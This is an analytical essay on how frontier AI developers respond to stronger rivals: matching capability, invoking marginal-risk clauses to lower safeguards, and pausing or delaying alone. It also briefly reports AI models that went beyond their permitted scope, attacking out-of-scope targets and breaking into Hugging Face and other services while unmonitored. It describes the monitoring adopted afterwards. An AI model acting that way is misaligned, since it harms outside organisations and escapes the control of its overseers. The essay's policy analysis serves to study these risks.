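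No developer in these cases responded to a more capable rival by knowingly releasing a model that had failed its safety tests. The documented harm from competition is quicker reviews and less time for testers to find new problems. That could still matter a great deal if testers would have found a serious problem in the missing weeks.

Hill and Stein could study thousands of projects because the Protein Data Bank recorded when each one started and finished, and how good the result was. AI has no equivalent record, so only a company itself could currently prove that competition has never made it drop a safety test. If developers published when they began testing each model, when they had planned to finish and which tests they dropped, outsiders could compare launches made when a rival's release was imminent with other launches.

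## Matching the rival's capability

A developer that matches a rival's capability builds and sells a model about as strong as the rival's while keeping its own safeguards. Anthropic has defended this choice in detail, and in February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy partly to keep the option open. The case for matching has four premises:

1. Safety research needs frontier models to study.
2. A company needs a place at the frontier to influence laws and other companies' practices.
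3. Revenue and staff follow capability, so a company that falls behind loses the means to do either.
4. Customers who choose the safer of two equally strong products are customers the rival loses.

The argument also assumes that the match won't speed up the rival by enough to cancel these benefits.

### Safety research at the frontier

Some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable models. For example, researchers can learn little from a model too weak to finish a cyberattack about how often a stronger one would carry out an attack without permission. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, similarly argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some key risks may not emerge until AI is highly advanced, which makes them hard to study beforehand.

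Researchers can study a frontier model without owning one, though. AISI discovered GPT-6 Astra's attacks on out-of-scope targets without training a model of its own, and anyone can download open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier. But outsiders usually can't change how a company trains its models or examine versions it hasn't released. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

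The first premise therefore holds more strongly for research on how to train a safe model than for research on how to test one. It also supports building frontier models but not necessarily selling them, although a company that sells nothing needs another way to pay for the training.

Competition can also leave researchers too little time to study the models they have. Anthropic says in its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests can't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

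### Influence on rivals and lawmakers

Anthropic hoped its original policy, published in September 2023, would start a race to the top. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, count 11 companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on the frameworks when writing rules for frontier developers.

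Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Karnofsky developed and promoted the idea with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments secured promises from 16 companies to publish frameworks of this kind. Some of the later frameworks may owe more to those governments than to Anthropic's example.

Anthropic wasn't in the lead either when it published its policy, during the long period when GPT-4 was the top model. OpenAI likewise copied Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators in September 2026, although GPT-6 Astra was about level with Anthropic's best model. Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he says that a race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

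These cases suggest that a company can influence its rivals from second place, so they are a better argument for staying close to the frontier than for overtaking everyone else. They don't show how far behind a company could fall before its rivals stopped paying attention. METR had no models and still helped start the spread of safety frameworks, though it needed developers to adopt them.

Publishing a framework takes little effort, so it would be stronger evidence of influence if rivals copied a precaution that has drawbacks for them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Such filters use computing power and sometimes block honest customers. Some other companies have added similar filters, and Anthropic cites OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI's framework also called for stronger safeguards at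 that level of capability, so OpenAI might have added the filters anyway. But it wrote that framework after Anthropic published its own, so Anthropic may have influenced the decision indirectly.

Amodei describes another way for good practices to spread. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a specific responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check the claim. Zvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

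The best argument that matching a rival gives a company influence over law is that the company can show which precautions are feasible. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a lot about which precautions companies can take without slowing down much, and that it is easier to require something developers already do. If a leading model has a strict filter and still sells well, rivals will struggle to persuade lawmakers that the filter would ruin them. A company with an obsolete model can't offer the same evidence. But so far this influence has mainly produced rules about publishing frameworks and assessing risks. Anthropic acknowledged when it rewrote its policy that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction with the US federal government.

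A developer's influence can also make rivals less careful. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return.

### Revenue, staff and customers

Staff consider more than capability when choosing an employer. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many of them joined because of its responsible practices. If so, a company might still recruit well after falling slightly behind if it kept its reputation, but might struggle to recruit if it broke its promises to keep up.

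Investors may also tolerate some restraint. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But this was one reaction to a short delay, by a company whose model had just taken the lead. Investors might respond differently to a company that was already behind and planned to stay there.

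Evidence about customers is even harder to interpret. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had 32% of business use of large language models, compared with 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped, but its models were also among the best at writing code. In the same survey, only 11% of respondents had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. This suggests that a small advantage in safety won't persuade many customers to leave a rival.

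None of these figures shows whether buyers would choose a safer but weaker model. To find out, researchers could offer businesses a choice between models with different prices, abilities and safety records. They could also compare how many customers left OpenAI and its competitors after the Hugging Face attack, if the companies released the data.

Customers also have more reason to pay for an honest agent than for a filter that mainly protects other people. Anthropic presumably advertises that Fable 5.2 blocks fewer legitimate requests because customers found the blocks annoying.

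Even if customers prefer the safer product, whether a stronger model from the careful company prevents accidents depends on how many of its new customers come from the rival. Suppose a customer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year with the less safe model and a 1% chance with the safer one. The careful company releases a stronger model and gains 20 customers. If 12 of them leave the rival and 8 are new to AI agents, the group's expected number of accidents falls from 0.24 to 0.20 a year. If only 8 leave the rival and 12 are new, it rises from 0.16 to 0.20. With these figures, the new model reduces expected accidents only if more than half of its new customers come from the rival.

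The fourth premise is also much stronger for misalignment than for misuse, because someone who wants to build a weapon has no reason to switch to a model that refuses to help. The careful company could win most of the rival's honest customers while the dangerous ones stayed with the rival. That would still reduce the rival's revenue, which might slow its next model, unless investors made up the difference.

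### Anthropic's old and new promises

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risks from its models "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The first version of an exception to this promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. It also promised to admit how dangerous the overall situation was and to press the US government for regulation.

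In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with narrower ones. It promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever rivals do, and moved stronger measures, such as security that could stop government-backed hackers from stealing its models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets out three situations in which a competitor's position changes what Anthropic must do.

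| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, and delay as needed until it does |
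| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also meets it if the pace of AI progress has doubled or Anthropic expects it to double, plausibly because of automated research, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Version 3.4 clarifies that this second test depends on the actual pace of progress, so Anthropic wouldn't consider the bar met if AI made research much faster but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

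Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies when a rival has a stronger but less safe model. If the rival's model is highly capable, Anthropic doesn't have the lead that the first promise requires. The second promise requires every relevant competitor to make a strong argument for safety, so it doesn't apply if the rival can't make one. If no model is highly capable yet, neither promise applies.

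The first promise may rarely apply. Anthropic would need clear evidence about models that its competitors keep secret, and leads in this market are usually short. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. It added a sentence saying so in version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026, after readers found the original wording unclear. Anthropic (2026) says it could also choose to pause under version 3.0. Under the current policy, the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when none of the three situations applies.

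If Anthropic decides that AI poses a high risk to the world, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain this in a public Risk Report. It must compare its capabilities and precautions with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing and list what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

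### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough that it wants to prepare.

The argument about pace assumes that rivals wouldn't slow down in response, which is uncertain because in Gan's race model they sometimes do. Staying in the race reduces the danger from the least careful developers only if Anthropic persuades them to improve, wins their customers or finds protections that they later adopt. The argument therefore depends on the premises about research, influence and customers.

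Karnofsky adds a more practical complaint about the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop developing new models, badly hurting the company for little public benefit. This put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that the model was still below the threshold or that the protections were good enough. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure. Under the new policy, a company can admit that its model is dangerous without automatically having to stop.

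Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to remain in this uncertain position for a long time. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped during that period, it would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. A company that is winning is also more credible when it proposes that everyone stop.

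This is a good case against promising to pause when a threshold is crossed, but a weaker one against firm promises in general. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have much weakened its position at the frontier.

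### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi accuses Anthropic of breaking promises people had relied on. His best evidence is what employees said about the old policy. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

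Hubinger replies that he had said only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including if competitors didn't make similar commitments. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise.

The old exception doesn't fully answer the charge. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards after a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent protections. As Zvi notes, Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first. People who trusted the old policy knew it could change but had good reason to expect its basic promise to survive.

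Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company accountable. Zvi doesn't conclude that Anthropic should have kept the promise either, and prefers an open change to a quiet breach later. Williams and Freund were initially negative but came to a similar view. They decided that honesty was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't follow, or using the exception and arguing that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.

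Zvi worries more that Anthropic can now point to a worse competitor whenever it wants to go ahead. Anthropic must publish its reasoning, which makes this harder to do quietly, but it also writes the report, decides what to leave out and sets its own safety goals. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. A change in April 2026 also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review, though Zvi doesn't have much confidence in the Trust.

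Karnofsky thinks that public goals can push a company to improve its safety even without the threat of a pause, and there is some early evidence for this. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. But Anthropic judged its own success, and nothing suggests that the goal ever threatened to delay a product. Holding back a profitable model to meet one of these goals would be better evidence.

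In April, Zvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The delay Anthropic announced in November is a partial test. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the company's delays as costly. The six-week delay is hardly an extended pause, but Anthropic did slow down after dropping its promise to do so.

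### Whether the match speeds up the rival

The strongest objection to matching is that it gives the rival a reason to release something even stronger. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi argues that Anthropic competes on both capability and safety, so it encourages other companies to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its precautions. If those precautions are inadequate, as he believes, the harm from encouraging more powerful AI outweighs the benefit of spreading them.

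In at least one documented case, a competitor changed a leading developer's plans by matching its model. After DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. DeepSeek wasn't trying to be the safe alternative, but an equally strong model from a careful company would put similar pressure on OpenAI.

A defender of matching could reply that when several companies are at the frontier, any one of them adds little competitive pressure. That may be true, but a company that doesn't affect its rivals' pace may have little influence on their safety practices either, which weakens the case for matching. The defender would have to explain why rivals would adopt the company's precautions without also responding to its products.

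Finding out which effect is larger requires knowing what rivals had planned before the company matched the more capable model. If matching sped up the race, rivals would bring forward training runs and launches or cut planned tests soon afterwards. If matching preserved the company's influence, rivals would adopt burdensome precautions that the company had introduced and they hadn't already planned. They would also copy the company more often when it was near the frontier than when it had fallen behind. Embedded evaluators could record the plans and any later changes, even if the companies kept the details confidential.

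Anthropic's six-week delay is a chance to look for both effects. If its progress had been pushing its rivals to move faster, some of them should now feel able to take more time. But OpenAI's new safety rules were already slowing its releases, so a later OpenAI launch would be weak evidence unless the company gave Anthropic's delay as the reason.

Along with the delay, Anthropic announced a new precaution of waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones. If rivals adopt the same waiting period even as they overtake Anthropic, a company can influence them without matching every release. If they ignore it, but had copied similarly burdensome precautions when Anthropic was ahead, the case for staying at the frontier becomes stronger.

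## Lowering safeguards because a rival's are lower

A company that matches its rival's capability but keeps stricter safeguards may still lose customers, because its model refuses work that the rival's accepts. It could try to win them back by loosening its filters, opening restricted features to more people or monitoring less. The usual defence is the marginal-risk argument that strict safeguards prevent little harm if people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

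Suppose a company's filter stops 20 network attacks a year and also blocks 50,000 harmless requests from security staff (these numbers are invented). A rival then releases a model that complies with the attackers' requests, and 18 of the 20 attackers switch to it. The filter now stops only two attacks a year but blocks just as many harmless requests. The company could reasonably decide that the filter is no longer worthwhile, unless the two remaining attacks would be terrible. If the attackers wanted a biological weapon, stopping two of them would be reason enough to keep the filter.

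The argument for lowering safeguards depends on how many attackers would otherwise switch to the rival's model, and a company can easily overestimate this. Some people give up after a refusal, and others can't run an open-weight model on their own machines. A company that hosts its model can also spot suspicious customers and close their accounts, but only if it keeps looking for them.

### When the argument holds and when it lapses

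The argument is strongest when the rival has released the weights of a model with weak protections. GLM-5.2, which refused none of the dangerous tasks SaferAI gave it, will remain available whatever its developer does.

Even then, the argument covers only help that the open model can give. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 solved none of its multi-stage attacks, so the release of GLM-5.2 gives the developer of a stronger model no reason to allow help with those attacks. The developer could unblock only the simpler requests that GLM-5.2 handles well, but this is difficult to do safely because an attacker can break a hard task into simple ones.

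If the rival hosts its model, it can repair the filter or withdraw the model. Attackers would then get the most help from a company that had loosened its own safeguards in the meantime. To prevent this, that company would have to notice the change and restore its safeguards quickly, after its customers had got used to a more permissive product. If both companies have loosened their filters, each can cite the other as a reason not to tighten them.

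The rival's model also has to be available to the same people as the developer's own. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A competitor couldn't use this model to justify selling similar abilities to everyone, because OpenAI gives access only to vetted security customers.

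### How small additions add up

A company may be right that its own release adds little risk and still contribute to a large increase. In an invented example, a rival's release raises the number of harmful uses from 10 to 100 a year. Three more developers then loosen their safeguards to the same level, one after another, and each raises the total by 15%, bringing it to about 152 a year.

| Release | Harmful uses added | Total per year |
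|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | | 10 |
| The rival | 90 | 100 |
| Second developer | 15 | 115 |
| Third developer | 17 | 132 |
| Fourth developer | 20 | 152 |

Each of the last three developers can say that it added only 15% to the total, but together they raised it by about half. They account for more than a third of the whole increase from 10 to 152, although each could blame the first rival.

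Whether the second developer's 15 harmful uses look small depends on the baseline. They are few compared with 100, but more than all the harmful uses before the rival's release. Each release also raises the baseline for the next developer, so the same 15% allows more harm each time.

The total might grow more slowly in practice. If attackers treat the models as interchangeable, the second release adds almost nothing. If the number of harmful uses added starts at 15 and halves with each new release, the total never passes 130. It would keep growing at 15% only if each release reached people the earlier ones hadn't, perhaps because it was cheaper, easier to use or better in their language.

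A developer could guard against this by asking what would happen if every company in its position made the same choice. In the example, it would then consider 52 added harmful uses instead of 15. It could also use the world before the first rival's release as the baseline for measuring the harm it adds. Both methods would stop it from treating each rival's carelessness as permission to add more harm, though it would still have to decide how much harm to accept.

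### Why it fails for misalignment

An attacker who gets help from one model no longer needs it from another, but a misaligned model can cause an incident whether or not another model does. Suppose two systems each have a 2% chance of a serious incident in a year, and neither affects the other. The chance that neither has one is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%, so the chance of at least one incident is 3.96%, almost double the risk from a single system.

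The rival's model would make little difference to this calculation unless it were extraordinarily dangerous. If it had a 50% chance of a serious incident, adding the second system, with its 2% chance, would raise the chance of at least one incident from 50% to 51%. That one-percentage-point increase is still half of the second system's own risk, and it leaves out years in which both systems fail, when two incidents would usually do more damage than one.

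Failures in real systems may not be independent. If both companies copied the same flawed training method, their models might fail under the same conditions. The chance of at least one incident would then be less than 3.96%, but the models would tend to fail together, so the lower figure would not be a good reason to weaken safeguards.

A company might be tempted to cut precautions like OpenAI's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since introduced much broader monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI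 expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

A rival that did without such monitoring would save money and time, but OpenAI would need it just as much.

### OpenAI's clause and its four conditions

OpenAI wrote the marginal-risk argument into its safety framework on April 15, 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of such harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create new kinds of risk. If another developer reaches either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area of capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change,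 sets out four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
3. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The full framework also requires OpenAI to share information that supports its claim to be more protective. Under these limits, OpenAI couldn't use the clause just because a rival's chatbot was ruder or refused fewer questions, and it couldn't lower its cybersecurity safeguards because a rival had been careless about biology.

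The first condition is looser in the framework than in the announcement. The announcement refers to a rival that releases a dangerous system, while the framework also covers one that develops such a system without releasing it. A system that nobody outside the rival company can use hardly weakens the case for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse.

The third condition doesn't specify the baseline for judging an increase in risk. OpenAI does specify one when it defines High capability in biology. A model meets that definition if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model can't make OpenAI's look less dangerous on this measure. But when OpenAI decides whether weaker safeguards would increase overall risk, it could use a world in which the rival has already released its model as the baseline. All three later developers in the invented example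 could pass that test if OpenAI didn't count 15% as "meaningful".

The fourth condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective than the rival's, but they can be only slightly more protective. If the rival blocks 20% of attackers' attempts, OpenAI could replace a filter that blocks 90% with one that blocks 25% and still meet the condition. If the rival's model is open-weight and refuses nothing, almost any filter would qualify. The condition therefore offers the least protection in the cases where the marginal-risk argument is strongest.

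OpenAI's framework describes separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, but the clause doesn't distinguish between them, so read literally it could allow OpenAI to relax either. A model with High capability in cybersecurity requires both, including safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. The third condition ought to rule out relaxing the safeguards against misalignment, because a second dangerous system adds risk. Still, the clause would be clearer if it covered only misuse.

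OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may advise, but the clause doesn't require any of them to confirm that the rival's safeguards are worse or that OpenAI's remain better.

A rival's release can also influence OpenAI when it doesn't invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and the four conditions don't apply to this ordinary review. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it may summarise or redact them, so a rival's weak safeguards could help justify a release without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

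### Whether OpenAI has used it

OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause. It would have to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't made one, though outsiders couldn't easily tell if rivals' releases had affected an ordinary safety review.

An opportunity to lower safeguards may already have arisen. OpenAI's definition of High capability in cybersecurity includes automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 built exploits for Firefox. That doesn't prove it meets the definition, because finding new flaws is harder than building exploits for known ones, but OpenAI would have had grounds to investigate.

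The clause also seems to have survived the revisions of 2026. In May, OpenAI published a separate framework to meet new legal requirements, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, without mentioning the clause or rival developers. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI used the same levels for GPT-6 Cyber in November.

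OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices, but no replacement for the 2025 version seems to have appeared. Until one does, OpenAI can still lower its safeguards, though most of the changes it has announced since August have made its requirements stricter.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, and on November 30 it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Asking every developer to be more careful is a better response than arguing that rivals' weaker precautions entitle OpenAI to relax its own, although OpenAI would benefit commercially if its rivals had to slow down too.

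### Other companies' frameworks and the EU code

Anthropic had its own version of the clause until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is broader. It states that some precautions have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that Google's own adoption may depend on whether other developers do something similar. A company could use this wording to justify never introducing a precaution, as well as weakening an existing one. Unlike OpenAI's clause, it includes no promise to announce the decision or to keep the company's safeguards stronger than those of the least careful rival.

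Under Meta's framework of February 2025, marginal risk matters earlier, when Meta classifies a model. A model reaches the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. On a literal reading, once a rival's model enables the same scenario, Meta's next model no longer does so uniquely. The rival's release would then change how Meta classifies its model, and Meta could lower its safeguards without a special exception.

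OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for deciding which dangers to track, but OpenAI's criteria avoid this problem. OpenAI asks whether people could cause the harm with existing tools "without access to frontier AI", so rivals' frontier models don't count as existing tools.

xAI's framework of August 2025 puts more weight on benefits. It allows for the possibility that releasing a model with a high risk of misuse in cyberattacks would still be good overall, for example because it helped defenders more than attackers. This could justify weaker safeguards even if no rival had weakened its own. It also sets a harder test in one respect, because the company has to show a benefit and can't just point out that the damage has already been done.

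The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a company to decide whether the serious risks from its own model are acceptable before going ahead. The company can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies when another company's model is dangerous.

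The code could limit what OpenAI gains from its clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the code and California's frontier AI law, says the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable unless it adds enough protection. The rules on accepting risk contain no exception for a careless competitor. They also cover much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

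OpenAI would therefore have to meet these rules even if it relaxed its requirements under the Preparedness Framework. But it has some discretion, because its risk assessments can draw on market analyses and evidence from other deployed models. It could conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable partly because similar help was available elsewhere.

### The critics and their opponents

OpenAI's clause attracted criticism within a day. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused AI companies of openly racing to build systems that nobody can control while admitting the enormous risks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) presents his statement alongside criticism of the clause, but his complaint is about the industry as a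 whole, and he doesn't explain why the four conditions would fail.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the clause showed that none of the company's safety promises was fixed and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. If he is right, the clause's conditions offer little protection, because OpenAI interprets them itself and would be under the most pressure when a rival was ahead.

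Goldman and Kahn also write that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical systems, but their account leaves out that OpenAI would still have to meet all four conditions, and that the framework separately requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust a requirement, but nothing in it suggests that a rival's release would be enough to remove the requirement altogether.

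The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises much of the framework but welcomes the clause because it commits OpenAI to announcing any change and providing evidence that the company is still safer than the rival. The clause could also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The author doesn't trust OpenAI to remain more protective, but thinks a public promise is better than none. The post also argues that the framework is too vague to constrain OpenAI much, since it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

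Supporters of such clauses can also reply that a fixed rule ignores changes in the world. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model that explains how to exploit a common flaw, refusing to explain the flaw to the engineers who have to repair it may do more harm than good. Defenders could also gain much from capable models such as GPT-6 Cyber. CNA reports that OpenAI has given 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the maintainers of Linux.

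This is a good argument for helping defenders, but helping them doesn't require weakening safeguards for everyone. OpenAI can provide these abilities to vetted security teams and keep refusing other users. Vetting has drawbacks, and a small company may struggle to get approval, but a developer should at least consider it before citing a rival's release as a reason to open access to the public.

A promise to match rivals' weaker safeguards could, in principle, make those rivals more careful. If a company knows that its competitors will relax their filters as soon as it relaxes its own, it can expect to gain fewer customers. But it may also feel less guilty about going first. The promise would have little effect on a developer that releases open weights for other reasons, such as winning users abroad or weakening competitors that charge for access.

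OpenAI could answer many of these objections and still adapt to what rivals do. It could limit the clause to misuse, compare the added risk with the level of risk before the rival's release, and restore its safeguards if the rival repairs or withdraws the model. Outside testers could confirm that OpenAI's protections were still better.

None of this would satisfy someone who shares Marcus's doubt that OpenAI will keep promises that become expensive. OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors kept releasing models, which is some evidence against the strongest form of that doubt. But it did so after its own models had attacked outside organisations. It has not yet faced the situation the clause describes, in which a rival is winning customers with weaker safeguards and no recent disaster has made OpenAI cautious.

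## Holding back alone

A developer can also respond to a stronger rival by holding back, without waiting for others to agree to do the same. Leading AI companies delayed, restricted or paused something at least eight times in 2026. Most of these episodes lasted weeks, and most followed a problem with the company's own models.

### Four forms of restraint

Delaying a release is the mildest form of holding back, because the company has a finished model and still intends to sell it. It can also limit access, for example to security firms it has vetted. Withholding goes further, because the company decides not to sell that version at all, though its own staff may use it. Pausing training is the most severe, because it stops the company from creating the more capable model.

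The most severe form of holding back isn't always the most useful. Limiting access works against misuse because fewer attackers can reach the model, but it does little about misalignment, which can cause damage before any customer uses the model. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and they also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI could have kept a promise never to sell those models and still had the incident.

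Withholding a model doesn't necessarily slow AI development either. Mills reports that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI have debated reserving future frontier models for internal use. The companies could then sell products built with the models, in fields such as science and mathematics, without selling the models themselves. An unreleased model can still do a lot of research. An Anthropic mathematician used one to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A company could use a similar model to help build that model's successor.

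Companies also use the word "pause" for narrow measures. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause that covered only reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

### Leaders and followers

Suppose one company could release a dangerous new model on January 1, and a second could release an equally capable one with equally weak safeguards on April 1. The table counts the months until the end of the year.

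| Who waits three months | Months in which attackers can use at least one model | Total months the two models are in service |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 21 |
| The leader | 9 | 18 |
| The follower | 12 | 18 |

Attackers get nothing until April if the leader waits, but a delay by the follower does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers use the leader's model instead.

A delay reduces the risk from misalignment by the same amount whichever company waits. If each model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in each month of service, a three-month delay lowers the expected number of accidents from 0.21 to 0.18. People who dismiss a follower's restraint because the dangerous technology is already available are thinking of misuse rather than misalignment.

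The calculation assumes that the danger depends on how many models are in service, not on how many people use them. If accidents depend on the number of users, a careful follower that waits may leave more people using its rival's less aligned model, and its delay could cause accidents instead of preventing them.

A leader can't gain more time than its lead. If it waited five months in this example, the follower would arrive first, and the last two months would delay only the leader's own model. The leader also has to guess how long its lead is, because rivals keep their best models private. If most leads last about seven weeks, as on Epoch's index, a leader acting alone can usually delay when a new capability first arrives by only weeks.

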